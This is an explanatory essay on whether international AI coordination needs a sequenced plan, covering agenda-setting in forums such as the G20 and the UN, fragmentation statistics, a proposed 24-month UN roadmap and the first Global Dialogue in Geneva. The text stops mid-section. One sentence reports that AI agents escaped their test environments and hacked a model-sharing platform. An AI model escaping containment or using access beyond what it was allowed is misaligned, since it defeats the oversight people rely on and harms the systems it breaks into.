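# Does international coordination on AI need a shared, sequenced plan, and who should set its agenda?

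## What a shared plan means, and who coordinates AI policy now

International coordination on artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort by governments, international organisations, standards bodies and companies to align their policies on the technology. In May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted the first intergovernmental principles on AI. By the end of 2026 a diplomat working on AI might also have to follow the G7, the G20, a series of AI summits, a European treaty, a network of government testing institutes, several standards committees and two new UN bodies. Scholars of international relations call this a regime complex, meaning a set of overlapping institutions on one subject with no single body above them.

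Opinions differ on whether to consolidate today's scattered efforts to coordinate AI policy. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, want the UN to gather them into a single roadmap. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, argue that only a distributed network of bodies can keep up with the pace of AI, and that governments should extend the network instead of consolidating it. The disagreement is partly about evidence and partly a result of "coordination" having four different meanings.

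### Principles, plans, rules and institutions

Common principles set out shared aims. In June 2019, for example, the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, endorsed AI principles drawn from the OECD's. The principles are non-binding and have no deadlines, and the G20 has no permanent secretariat to oversee them.

A shared plan assigns tasks and dates. For example, the European Union published a Coordinated Plan on AI in December 2018 that asked member states to write national strategies by mid-2019. At the time, the EU had no AI law or AI office, and it did not publish its AI ethics guidelines until April 2019.

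Common rules specify either what people must do or how machines must behave to work together. The internet runs on the second kind, and governments with opposite views on free speech use the same protocols. *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026) describes how the Internet Engineering Task Force writes the technical standards and regional registries coordinate the numbers that networks use as addresses, with no institution in authority over the whole.

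A common institution is a standing body with members and a mandate. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) supplies evidence to governments. It cannot make rules, and it has no schedule of agreements to work through.

A roadmap is a shared written plan that lists what governments will agree on, in what order and by when, and who will do the work. It need not lead to identical laws or require a new agency. Its drafters may want only interoperability, meaning arrangements that let different national rules work together.

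Sequencing is the choice of which steps come first and which later steps depend on them. The simplest way to sequence is by calendar. Steps can also follow a legal order, as in a framework convention, a treaty that fixes aims and procedures first and leaves detailed duties to later protocols. Negotiators can also tie a step to a capability threshold, a level of measured AI ability that triggers a duty such as testing or a meeting of states. According to Komaitis, a call that more than 30 mostly European countries signed in September 2026 suggests exploring an institution that could convene states when frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, crosses such thresholds. The prime minister of Norway and the president of Finland led the call. Norway is a middle power, a state with diplomatic or economic weight that does not lead in frontier AI.

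A plan whose steps are tied to dates becomes outdated if models improve faster than its drafters expected. Tying the steps to thresholds avoids this, but someone has to measure whether a threshold has been reached, and the states concerned have to believe the result.

### The four levers of an agenda

Agenda-setting means deciding which issues a forum takes up, in what order, on what timetable and with which participants. A person or government can make some of these decisions without having a vote on the outcome.

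The G20 presidency passes to a different country each year, and the chair has wide freedom over which issues to promote. Ahead of the leaders' summit planned for Miami in December, Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that a White House official said Washington would press members not to establish new AI oversight bodies. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) recommends that Britain use its presidency to seek global guardrails against losing control of powerful AI. If Britain did so, it would be asking the same members for nearly the reverse of what Washington wants.

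Secretariats and funders can influence which issues are discussed before a meeting opens, through the papers they prepare or pay for. The OECD prepared a report on generative AI for Japan's G7 presidency in 2023. Norway paid for the study by Camelli and de Mooij, which offers the UN a list of topics, though this does not mean Norway dictated the list. Delegates with little time and small staffs will often start from whatever draft exists.

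The order of an agenda matters because meetings run out of time and early items shape the discussion of later ones. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, proposed a UN policy dialogue with two meetings a year, one focused more on opportunities and the other more on risks. A chair who began with opportunities would probably hear first from countries that lack computing power and training, while one who began with risks would let the few states able to test frontier models lead the early discussion. A secretariat can also influence the order by having a scientific report ready before or only after the debate, and a funder can do so by paying for work on opportunities or risks first.

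The actual timetable differs from that proposal. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue), a forum that does not negotiate treaties and meets for two days alongside an existing summit. That summit's host therefore has some influence over the Global Dialogue's date and location. Camelli and de Mooij warn against filling the two days with scripted national statements. They also note that the UN gave the process no new money from its regular budget, so work between sessions depends on voluntary contributions. Donors can therefore speed up or slow down the process by choosing whether to pay for preparatory meetings.

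A host government usually controls the guest list. Britain, for example, invited China to the first AI summit in 2023. The G7 could not admit China as a member without becoming a different kind of group. A chair can give companies and campaigners speaking time or keep them out of the room, a secretariat can accept written and remote contributions, and a funder can pay for flights for delegations that would not otherwise attend.

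### The main forums and who steers them

At the OECD, member governments set the agenda through committees that work by consensus, and a permanent staff in Paris drafts the texts. In July 2024 the OECD formed a single partnership with the Global Partnership on AI, until then a separate group of governments. The partnership had 46 member countries by February 2026.

The G7 Hiroshima process began under Japan's presidency in 2023. It produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI and, in February 2025, a reporting framework for them to describe how they manage risks. The OECD's staff handle the reporting, but the country holding the G7 presidency decides how much attention the process gets each year.

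The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and continued in Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. They have no permanent secretariat, and each host picks the theme, which was "Safety" in Britain, "Action" in France and "Impact" in India. The guest list has also grown. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) records 91 countries and international organisations as signatories of the New Delhi declaration.

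The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, negotiated a binding framework convention on AI between 2022 and 2024. The Council's member governments set the mandate, and several non-members, including the United States, Canada and Japan, helped draft it.

A network of AI safety institutes links government bodies that test advanced models. The United States chaired the network's first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024. The institutes choose joint projects among themselves, but each answers to its own government, whose priorities can change. In 2025, for example, the United States renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

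Standards bodies write technical specifications that companies adopt voluntarily unless a law or contract requires them. The main ones are the International Organization for Standardization, the International Electrotechnical Commission, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. Their expert committees propose and draft the standards, which favours firms and countries that can spare the experts. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence counted 3 AI-related standards from these bodies in 2018 and 117 by mid-2024, and found that the standards have no common definitions of fairness, safety or transparency.

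At the UN, the President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for the Global Dialogue. The first were the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, who shaped the opening session in Geneva in July 2026 within limits the Assembly had set. The Assembly also appoints the Scientific Panel's 40 members from a list the Secretary-General recommends. The members decide what their reports cover, within the Panel's mandate.

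### What the figures on fragmentation count

Advocates of a single plan often begin with fragmentation, meaning many rules and forums with no common frame, whether they conflict or merely overlap. Camelli and de Mooij cite two figures that recur in this argument: 2,220 AI-governance initiatives worldwide as of November 2025, and 118 countries "excluded" from the international ones.

The figure of 2,220 comes from an OECD database, *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator*, which collects public AI policies and projects from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. Very few of them concern coordination between states. Twenty entries on display in 2026 include a Turkish system for marking exam answers, a transcription tool for civil servants, an ordinance of the municipality of Escobar and Canada's national AI strategy. Eleven of the twenty describe public bodies using or building AI tools. None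 is an agreement between governments on AI policy. The closest is software that helps climate negotiators compare one another's submissions. The database also has an entry for itself, *Global AI Initiatives Navigator (GAIIN)* (2025). The twenty entries are not a random sample, but they show that "initiative" here means almost anything a public authority does with or about AI.

The growth of the total is just as hard to interpret. In July 2025 *Introducing the OECD.AI Policy Navigator* put it at over 1,300, so it rose by some 900 in about four months. Much of that increase probably came from data entry rather than new government activity. *Global AI Initiatives Navigator* (OECD.AI, 2025) said that staff would be adding entries from a project that monitors the EU's Coordinated Plan, along with other initiatives reported that year, and expected to finish in the last quarter of 2025. The total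 is sound evidence that public authorities are doing a great deal about AI, and it may well be too low because more than half the world's states are missing, but it cannot show whether those authorities' rules conflict.

The 118 has a firmer basis and a narrower meaning. UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence staff and members took seven initiatives from outside the UN and checked which of the 193 member states were party to each:

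- the OECD AI principles (2019)
- the G20 AI principles (2019)
- the drafting group for the Council of Europe convention (2022–2024)
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a G7 ministers' statement (2023)
- the Bletchley declaration (2023)
- the Seoul ministerial declaration (2024)

A country counted as "party" to an initiative if it had endorsed the relevant document, a much lighter commitment than ratifying a treaty. Seven countries were party to all seven initiatives and 118 to none. All 29 countries in the Western European group had joined at least one, while 48 of 54 African countries, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean had joined none.

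Those regional differences are real and support the complaint that most of the global South had no part in drafting these texts. But the sample exaggerates the contrast. One of the seven items is a G7 statement, so only G7 members could have been party to all seven, and all of them were. The G20 principles were likewise limited to that group's members. The count also leaves out regional agreements, UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, and two UN General Assembly resolutions from 2024.

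Regional work is a large omission. *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) is a study of AI policy in the Asia-Pacific forum APEC, the Southeast Asian group ASEAN, the African Union and the G20. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) lists varied efforts, including an AI cooperation forum between China and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and a declaration on AI in the media from South East Europe and Türkiye. A list of that kind is a better starting point than the OECD's total for finding out how many international efforts exist.

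Later citations of the figure often omit these limits. UN Geneva (2025) wrote that 118 countries were party to none of the "significant" international initiatives, without explaining how the sample was chosen. Camelli and de Mooij cite a software vendor's blog for the number, and mention only in an endnote that it covers just inter-regional initiatives. Draft slides hosted by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, add a rarely repeated detail that only nine of the 118 were among the top 60 AI nations. The figure is therefore more about who gets a say than about gaps in the oversight of leading developers.

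The 2024 count is also out of date. In that sample, 75 countries had joined at least one initiative and 118 had joined none. The New Delhi declaration now has 91 signatories, so unless 16 or more of them are organisations, at least one of the 118 has since signed an international text on AI. All 118 can also attend the Global Dialogue.

Finding out whether rules differ requires reading them, and Digital Policy Alert, an independent repository of policy changes in the digital economy, comes closer to doing that. Global Trade Alert (2024) compared eleven AI rulebooks and found that governments draw on ten policy areas and impose different requirements in the name of the same OECD principles. At that time, the count of AI regulation and enforcement developments was over 600. *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Taha, 2026) reports that by autumn 2026 the repository was following more than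 60 jurisdictions daily. These totals also measure activity, because a "development" can be a regulation in force, a bill that a parliament has just begun to consider, or the opening of a case against one company. The comparison of rulebooks is stronger evidence that rules differ, and a company that sells in several of those markets has to meet each set of requirements. The comparison does not settle whether the remedy is a master plan or a few agreements on mutual recognition.

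### Three questions for every case

The proposals and events since 2025 differ in form, from a UN brief to an open letter, and three questions make them comparable.

The order of steps in a shared plan affects which countries it serves, because the later steps may never be carried out. A plan that starts with testing frontier models serves different countries from one that starts with access to computing power.

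The choice of order in a shared plan may rest with a vote of 193 states, a single host government, or a few officials and the donor who pays for their work. Even a plan whose contents have wide support can meet resistance because of who drew it up.

American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations around the world use for AI work, according to ITU figures reported by Camelli and de Mooij. Chatham House therefore makes its advice to Britain conditional on both countries taking part. Some measures would still be worth taking if either country stayed out, such as shared training for regulators or common rules for government purchasing. But a limit on the most capable models would be hard to enforce if the country where the developer trains them had not agreed to it.

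## A proposal for one UN roadmap in 24 months

The fullest proposal for a single plan appeared in January 2026, six months before the Global Dialogue first met. Camelli and de Mooij wrote it at New York University's Center on International Cooperation, a non-profit research centre, and Norway funded the work. They want governments to negotiate a "Global AI Governance Roadmap", a document with six annexes, and to send it to the UN General Assembly after 24 months.

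### The case for one plan under the UN

Camelli and de Mooij give three reasons why they think scattered efforts will fall short. The first is that, unless states make shared commitments, nothing guarantees that poorer regions will gain from AI, and existing inequalities may widen. According to the ITU figures they cite, more than 150 countries have no AI computing hub. The inequality is real, but fragmentation did not cause it. A single set of rules would not bring data centres to countries that lack them unless it came with funding.

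Camelli and de Mooij's next reason is that a handful of firms and jurisdictions hold most of the computing power, data and technical skill. They fear a race to the bottom that pushes small countries and companies further to the margins. They don't explain how this would happen, but presumably governments that compete for the same few investors will loosen their rules to attract them. A common minimum standard would help prevent that, provided the governments that host the leading firms adopted it too.

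The last reason is that regulatory differences may become entrenched. Companies and regulators build their procedures around existing law, so a patchwork gets harder to undo every year. Meanwhile, compliance costs rise, loopholes open and the public loses trust. This is the best of the three arguments, because here a lack of coordination does cause the problem. But it is a much better argument for an agreement on interoperability than for a plan covering everything from elections to data centres. Camelli and de Mooij also claim that climate, migration and health policy advanced only once governments had gathered scattered initiatives into one agreement with annexes.

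Camelli and de Mooij want the UN to lead because a few states and firms build the most capable systems while people everywhere live with the consequences. They argue that rules written by those few would reflect their power. They concede that the OECD and the G7 can move faster on technical standards, but argue that only the UN can bring every government together with the companies that build AI and the groups that speak for the public. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* attributes the same reasoning to many of the countries that pushed for the new UN bodies. It also notes the deadlock in the Security Council and the shortage of money for UN aid work.

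Universal membership is a good reason to hold the discussion at the UN, but a weaker reason to put the UN in charge of the work, because including every country does not give an organisation the ability to test a model. Kerry (2024), in *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint*, argued that the UN should concentrate on access and training rather than build a superstructure over the networks that already coordinate AI policy. On that view, the UN would keep about a third of the Roadmap. De Mooij himself has since acknowledged, in the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), that the inclusiveness that makes a universal process legitimate also makes agreement on substance harder.

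### Three pillars and six annexes

The Roadmap would have three pillars, which Camelli and de Mooij call risks, rewards and rules. Each pillar would have two intended outcomes, each with an annex to deliver it.

| Pillar | Outcome | Annex | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Shared scientific and safety capacity for frontier models | I. Global Frontier AI Evaluation Framework | Common tests, risk categories, thresholds for disclosure |
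| Risks | Safeguards for public information | II. Declaration on AI and Information Integrity | Labelling of synthetic media, election safeguards, duties for platforms |
| Rewards | Fairer access to computing power, data and skills | III. AI Infrastructure Access Framework | Regional hubs, shared computing, multilingual data, a voluntary fund |
| Rewards | Accountable use of AI by governments | IV. Responsible Public-Sector AI Guidelines | Minimum standards for purchasing, audit and human oversight |
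| Rules | Less regulatory fragmentation | V. Regulatory Interoperability Mechanism | Baseline documentation, templates for mutual recognition |
| Rules | A coherent set of institutions | VI. Institutional Coherence Options Paper | A map of existing bodies and three models for coordinating them |

These are very different kinds of document. The UN Secretary-General would write Annex VI, which would only set out options: an AI governance council, a mechanism linking UN agencies, or an observatory. Annex IV would set out how governments should buy and run their own systems, and would also cover the private contractors who build most of them. Annex V would map which requirements in one country's law correspond to those in another's, so that a regulator could accept paperwork a company had prepared elsewhere. Existing bodies would still write the standards.

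Annex III comes closest to redistribution. It would pay for regional infrastructure, give researchers access to computing power, and support AI services that work by text message where internet connections are poor. Camelli and de Mooij call it the "AI Capacity and Access Framework" in their summary but use the title in the table elsewhere. Negotiators would have to settle which name was intended, because an infrastructure framework could stop at hardware and connections, while a capacity framework would also have to pay for training.

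### Three phases, with no start date

Scoping would take up the first six months. Governments would consult on common priorities and gaps, map existing initiatives, and endorse the six annexes as headings for later work.

The exploration phase would run from month 6 to month 18. Thematic roundtables would develop the content, mainly from papers by the Scientific Panel. By the end of the phase, the chairs would have published an interim report arranged by pillar and annex. The Panel would have written technical briefs on safety thresholds, evaluation protocols and fair access to computing power, and outside groups would have sent the drafters written submissions.

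In the synthesis phase, months 18 to 24, negotiators would write a first complete text, which the UN calls a "zero draft". They would turn it into a revised negotiating text after regional consultations, then submit the final Roadmap and its annexes to the General Assembly.

Camelli and de Mooij want scoping to keep the process free of "pre-set agendas", but one of its outputs is the endorsement of six annexes they had already chosen, so most of the agenda would be set before the first consultation. They say the six respond to gaps that member states identified, and states could presumably amend the list. But a government most concerned about AI's effect on jobs, which has no annex, would have to argue for a seventh or fit the subject into one of the existing six.

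They also leave the start of the 24 months undated. Counting from January 2026, scoping would end with the Geneva meeting in July, which fits their advice that the first Dialogue should confirm the structure and leave the drafting for later. Synthesis would then run from July 2027 to January 2028, overlapping with the Assembly's review, due in September 2027, of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement on digital cooperation that led to both UN bodies. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that created the Panel and the Dialogue, allows the Assembly to decide during that review whether they continue on the same terms. Governments could therefore be reopening the forum's mandate during the final negotiation.

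If the 24 months started instead with the Dialogue's launch in September 2025, the plan's end would coincide with the review. But the scoping phase would then have closed in March 2026, about two months after Camelli and de Mooij published their proposal.

### One annex from start to finish

Annex I, the Global Frontier AI Evaluation Framework, shows what each participant would be expected to do under the plan. Camelli and de Mooij describe its contents only in general terms. A hypothetical rule would require a developer to disclose its safety tests once a model can break into well-defended computer systems without human help.

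During scoping, officials would collect existing tests and duties. The European Union has binding requirements for some general-purpose models, while Camelli and de Mooij describe the United States as relying on executive orders, voluntary disclosure and non-binding guidance. Many countries have no means of testing models. The G7 has its reporting framework, and the ITU adopted a benchmarking standard in March 2025, as Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI* reports. Governments would compare these, identify gaps and agree that the Roadmap should include an annex on frontier testing, but they would not yet have to agree on the hacking rule.

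The exploration phase would have to settle what "well-defended" means and how to measure it. The Panel would write a brief on the available tests. National regulators, whom Camelli and de Mooij name as co-developers of this annex, would explain which tests they could run, and companies would contribute results from their own tests. Rapporteurs could then set out the options in a technical note. These might include a fixed score on a common test or a judgement by each country's testing institute. The chairs would record in their interim report where governments agreed and disagreed.

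During synthesis, the rule would become a paragraph of the zero draft. Governments would argue over its wording in regional consultations, where countries without a testing institute might ask to see the results too. If the paragraph stayed in the draft, the Assembly would receive it along with the other five annexes.

#### Who supplies the evidence

Camelli and de Mooij would leave scientific and technical assessment to the Panel alone. They say it collects and validates safety data, defines evaluation protocols and recommends benchmarks. The UN General Assembly gave it the narrower job of synthesising and analysing existing research in an annual summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", with thematic briefs where needed. Under those terms the Panel could report what researchers know about models' hacking ability, but recommending the level of that ability at which a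 duty to disclose should begin would come close to prescribing policy.

The Panel has shown that it can produce evidence on frontier risks between its annual reports. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the Panel published an account in September 2026 of how AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped their test environments that July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Designing a test that governments will accept for future models is harder than describing a past incident. The United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026) reports that diplomats, officials and industry representatives whom the foundation gathered in February 2026 identified the lack of shared definitions of harm, safety thresholds and evaluation methods as a major gap. Annex I is meant to fill that gap, but its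 drafters would have little agreed material to start from.

The newest evidence belongs to the companies, and Camelli and de Mooij accept that access to it depends on the companies' cooperation. The technology industry association CCIA (2026) told the UN it wanted the Dialogue to discuss domestic regulation based on voluntary international standards, and suggested that the chairs' summaries compile best practices. Companies could support both ideas and still object to a common disclosure threshold. The resolution also limits both UN bodies to non-military uses of AI. A test of hacking ability would come close to that limit, because criminals and armed forces can both use the same skills.

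#### Who holds the pen

Camelli and de Mooij propose that rapporteurs and experts prepare the technical notes, that the chairs write the interim report, and that governments keep full control of whatever they negotiate. They do not say who would write the zero draft. Companies, academics and campaigners could contribute in every phase, though some may struggle to do so at present. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* rates the UN process only "partly open", with barriers that make it harder for civil society to take part meaningfully.

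The chairs are the most likely drafters, but each pair serves for only one Dialogue. The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea took over in October 2026. On a timetable starting in January 2026, the first pair would have overseen scoping and the second pair most of exploration. Synthesis would begin after the second Dialogue ended. Annex I would therefore need a permanent staff to pass its technical notes and unfinished agreements from one pair of chairs to the next.

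#### Who could block it

No country has a veto in the General Assembly, so a majority could adopt the Roadmap over the objections of the United States or China. That would achieve little for Annex I, since developers in those two countries build most of the frontier models. In September 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026) judges that neither Washington nor Beijing shows much willingness to open its laboratories to a multilateral presence. It also points out that international nuclear safeguards looked politically impossible in 1953, but an agency to run them existed four years later, so present reluctance need not be permanent.

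A company could delay the annex more quietly by declining to share its results. Camelli and de Mooij offer no fallback for either case. They hope that a modest, well-organised process will reassure the major powers, and they want it to avoid a debate about technological sovereignty that would deepen the divide between rival blocs. Annex III has a similar weakness, because shared access to computing power would be hard to arrange without American or Chinese companies.

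### A negotiated text from a forum that does not negotiate

The plan's largest problem is its last phase, which ends with a zero draft and a negotiating text. Camelli and de Mooij themselves describe the Dialogue as a "non-negotiating format" and advise the chairs of the first meeting to use this to encourage candour. The resolution gives the Dialogue no power to adopt annexes. It allows the Dialogue to discuss cooperation and share lessons, after which the two chairs write a summary, as happened at the July 2026 meeting.

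Governments had considered something closer to what Camelli and de Mooij propose. In June 2025 a draft of the resolution, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), provided for consultations on a separate resolution on AI governance, which the Assembly would adopt before the Compact's review. By July, the United Nations' next draft (2025) had replaced this with "intergovernmental negotiations to elaborate a declaration". In August, five months before Camelli and de Mooij published their plan, the Assembly adopted a text with neither provision. It instead asked the chairs of the second Dialogue to hold consultations "to agree on common understandings on priority areas". Member states had seen both earlier versions and settled on a weaker one, though the drafts do not show who objected or why.

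Money is a more ordinary difficulty, because the plan would add a secretariat, regional workshops, roundtables and remote participation to a process with no new budget. The resolution invites donations from states, foundations and the private sector. It requires the UN to publish them, so anyone could at least see whether a company was helping to pay for talks on how governments should test its models.

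A 24-month plan starting in January 2026 would also include only four days of formal meetings for six annexes. The United Nations' *Draft Note on themes and structure of the Global Dialogue* scheduled one two-hour session in Geneva for both safety and interoperability, at the same time as another session, so a one-person delegation would have had to miss one of them. Camelli and de Mooij expect most of the work to happen between the annual meetings, which makes the lack of a budget for that work more serious.

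### Six subjects at once

Camelli and de Mooij's plan is "sequenced" in that governments consult, then study, then negotiate. But all six annexes go through those stages together. No annex has to wait for another, and none has an earlier deadline, so the plan mostly leaves open which agreement should come first.

Some of the annexes depend on one another. Annex V's baseline for documents needs a way to classify risks, which Annex I is supposed to supply for frontier models. Annex VI would map the existing bodies and help governments decide which should lead on what. It would be most useful before the other annexes were drafted, and the mapping exercise in the scoping phase would partly overlap with it. Camelli and de Mooij write that "starting with the public sector" would let governments model responsible use themselves, which comes close to naming a first step, but their timetable doesn't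 start the public-sector guidelines any earlier than the rest.

The Roadmap keeps the subjects together to link safety to access, so that capacity in poorer countries does not become an afterthought. A government with no frontier developers has little to gain from a testing framework alone, but it might support one that came with computing power and training. If negotiators settled testing first, that government would lose its leverage. But in a package, a dispute over election safeguards could hold up guidelines on government purchasing that nearly everyone accepts. At the United Nations Foundation's meeting in February, participants agreed that the Dialogue's agenda "must be selective and phased". The Roadmap is phased, but it is hard to call it selective when it covers frontier testing, elections, infrastructure, public administration, regulation and the design of institutions.

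### How the plan answers its critics

Camelli and de Mooij anticipate several of these objections, and their main answer is to ask less of governments. Their "minimum viable Roadmap" would have a short preamble, commitments under the three pillars and six annexes "presented as frameworks rather than binding obligations". Governments wary of a treaty could accept that more easily, and small missions would have less to negotiate. It would still need a mandate, since diplomats negotiate non-binding texts word by word as well. The non-binding approach also fits badly with Annex II, because they criticise existing work on information integrity for relying on voluntary commitments and want "enforceable expectations" for platforms and states. They could resolve this by dropping either the enforcement or the promise of a non-binding text.

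To address concerns about bureaucracy, the proposal calls for a light secretariat to handle coordination and documents, advised by a small group drawn from governments, companies, universities and civil society. The Panel would keep the scientific work. The secretariat would give the process continuity that changing pairs of chairs cannot. But even a small secretariat needs money for salaries, and under the resolution the Secretary-General is to support the process by drawing on existing UN staff.

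Camelli and de Mooij say that the Roadmap would complement existing bodies rather than duplicate them. The G20, the ITU and the standards organisations would carry on, and the UN would supply a common political frame and identify which body was best placed to lead on each subject. They expect resistance from those invested in efforts such as the G7's Hiroshima process, and they point to international tax, where a UN convention under negotiation has caused tension with the work of the OECD and G20. The comparison is apt but not entirely reassuring, because naming a lead body for each subject gives some organisations a larger role than others, even if none is closed. They also suggest that the mapping in Annex VI could later help states streamline institutional roles, and organisations that might lose responsibilities as a result may not see the Roadmap as complementary.

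Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) had advised governments to use the new UN bodies for their "actual – not aspirational – offerings". By November 2026, de Mooij was writing about the more modest task of reaching the common understandings that the new chairs must seek around the second Dialogue, on 3 and 4 May 2027. In *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), an article for the Center on International Cooperation, he noted that states still differed on the scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance. The common understandings could name some or all of the Roadmap's six subjects as priorities. Governments would need a new mandate to negotiate the annexes themselves. The Assembly could grant one at the review in September 2027, but Camelli and de Mooij's plan contains no step for requesting it.

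## The first UN Global Dialogue and what it left undecided

Resolution 79/325, which the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus, sets the rules for the Global Dialogue. It divides control of the agenda among several office-holders, none of whom can turn the discussion into an agreement.

### Who controls the agenda

The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each Dialogue, one of whom must come from a developed country and the other from a developing country. The co-chairs choose the main topics and afterwards write a summary, which governments neither negotiate nor adopt. The United Nations says this is deliberate, arguing that every country can take part on an equal footing when nobody is bargaining over a text.

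The resolution limits the choice of topics to seven areas, listed in this order: safe, secure and trustworthy AI; capacity gaps; social, economic and cultural implications; interoperability; human rights; transparency, accountability and human oversight; and open-source software, data and models. The co-chairs can combine or reorder these. Dropping one would be harder, because they would have to tell some group of states that a subject the whole Assembly had approved deserved no time.

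The Scientific Panel's members present their annual report at the Dialogue, and its two co-chairs can also brief the Assembly up to twice a year. Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share a nationality or affiliation. But nothing requires the Dialogue's co-chairs to consider the Panel's findings when they choose topics. They could not do so in 2026, because written submissions on the agenda closed on 30 April and the Panel published its first assessment on 1 July, five days before the meeting opened.

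Companies, universities and campaign groups, which the UN calls stakeholders, can send written submissions, ask to speak and hold side events. They can also help lead discussions. In Geneva, a government and a stakeholder co-led each thematic discussion, and the UN asked governments to nominate ministers or other senior figures as co-leads. Stakeholders have less say in setting priorities, the one step where agreement is expected under the resolution. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue are to hold "intergovernmental consultations" on priorities, to which stakeholders can only contribute views.

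The UN lists four donors that supported travel to Geneva, none of them a company: the ASEAN Foundation, Slovakia's foreign ministry and two German political foundations, Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung and Heinrich Böll.

### From 1,532 submissions to four clusters

The first co-chairs were Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* interprets the choice of two relatively small countries as an effort to shift influence away from the Western states that usually dominate such forums. Global Network Initiative is a coalition of companies and civil society groups concerned with free expression and privacy.

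Preparation took eight months and included regional, thematic and online consultations. Governments, organisations and individuals sent 1,532 written submissions. According to IT-Online, a South African technology news site, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building as the top theme, while most other groups ranked safety first. More than 500 submissions included a request for the process to continue after July.

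Anyone could write in, so these figures are weak evidence of world opinion. They are better evidence of a disagreement over what to address first. Many governments represent countries with little computing power and few trained staff, and for them capacity-building means money and equipment. Campaign groups and research institutes don't have to fill such shortages for a population, so they can more easily start with the risks.

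López and Tammsaar then grouped the seven areas into four clusters. The first covered opportunities and implications, the second combined capacity gaps with open-source models, the third combined safety with interoperability, and the fourth combined human rights with transparency and oversight. The UN stresses that the clusters did not reopen the seven areas. In November 2026 de Mooij, writing for the Center on International Cooperation, described the design of the clusters as part of the careful political work of keeping all member states on board.

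All the areas therefore remained, but in a new order. Safety, which came first in the resolution, was now in the third cluster. The United Nations draft programme scheduled thematic discussions on opportunities and capacity for the first day, and on safety and human rights for the second. This order is closer to the governments' ranking than to everyone else's, whether or not the co-chairs intended it.

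### Two days in Geneva

The UN counts over 3,000 participants at the meeting on 6 and 7 July, including delegations from 163 countries, six heads of state or government and more than 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 4,200 participants from over 170 countries. Even by the UN's count, roughly five-sixths of its member states sent a delegation, which no other forum on AI policy has matched.

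Secretary-General António Guterres opened the meeting with four priorities. *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, lists them as safety, human rights, capacity and transparency. If the list was in order of importance, that order was nearly the reverse of the programme's.

The Panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist. Their preliminary report warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth in AI's capabilities. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) highlights its findings on the lack of robust ways to evaluate autonomous AI agents, on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and on the environmental cost of large data centres. The Panel also counted more than 40 types of AI governance instrument worldwide, and found that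 most governance is voluntary and happens inside companies. Like the OECD's total, this count is of little use in judging whether rules conflict. The finding about voluntary governance matters more, because it means the developers of the most capable models largely decide for themselves how to test them.

Much of the meeting consisted of announcements. Guterres launched an AI Child Safety Pledge and a UN-supported network for capacity-building. He also pressed for a Global Fund for AI, which would need donors. An online "Partnerships Hub" displayed more than 350 commitments, announcements and initiatives volunteered by governments and stakeholders. The UN published them under the four clusters without ranking them.

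The draft programme set aside three hours on the second afternoon for drawing conclusions, with two for a session called the "Dialogue of Dialogues" and one for "Shaping the way forward". The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* shows that the final programme covered both in a single 90-minute session, held after national statements. This was the only time delegates had together to consider what should happen next. The discussion of safety grew from the two hours planned in the draft to almost three, according to the United Nations' transcript, *Thematic discussion 3*.

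### What the co-chairs recorded

López and Tammsaar published their 18-page summary on 8 September 2026. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas of "emerging convergence" they identify. The first is that AI holds great promise, provided that governments weigh opportunities against risks and build capacity as well as access. The second is that gaps in infrastructure, data and skills still determine which countries benefit, so investment and cooperation are essential. The third is that human rights, above all the protection of children, matter throughout an AI system's life. The fourth is that nobody can govern AI alone and the UN offers a distinctive place to work together.

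Setting these beside the seven areas in the resolution shows where convergence was thin.

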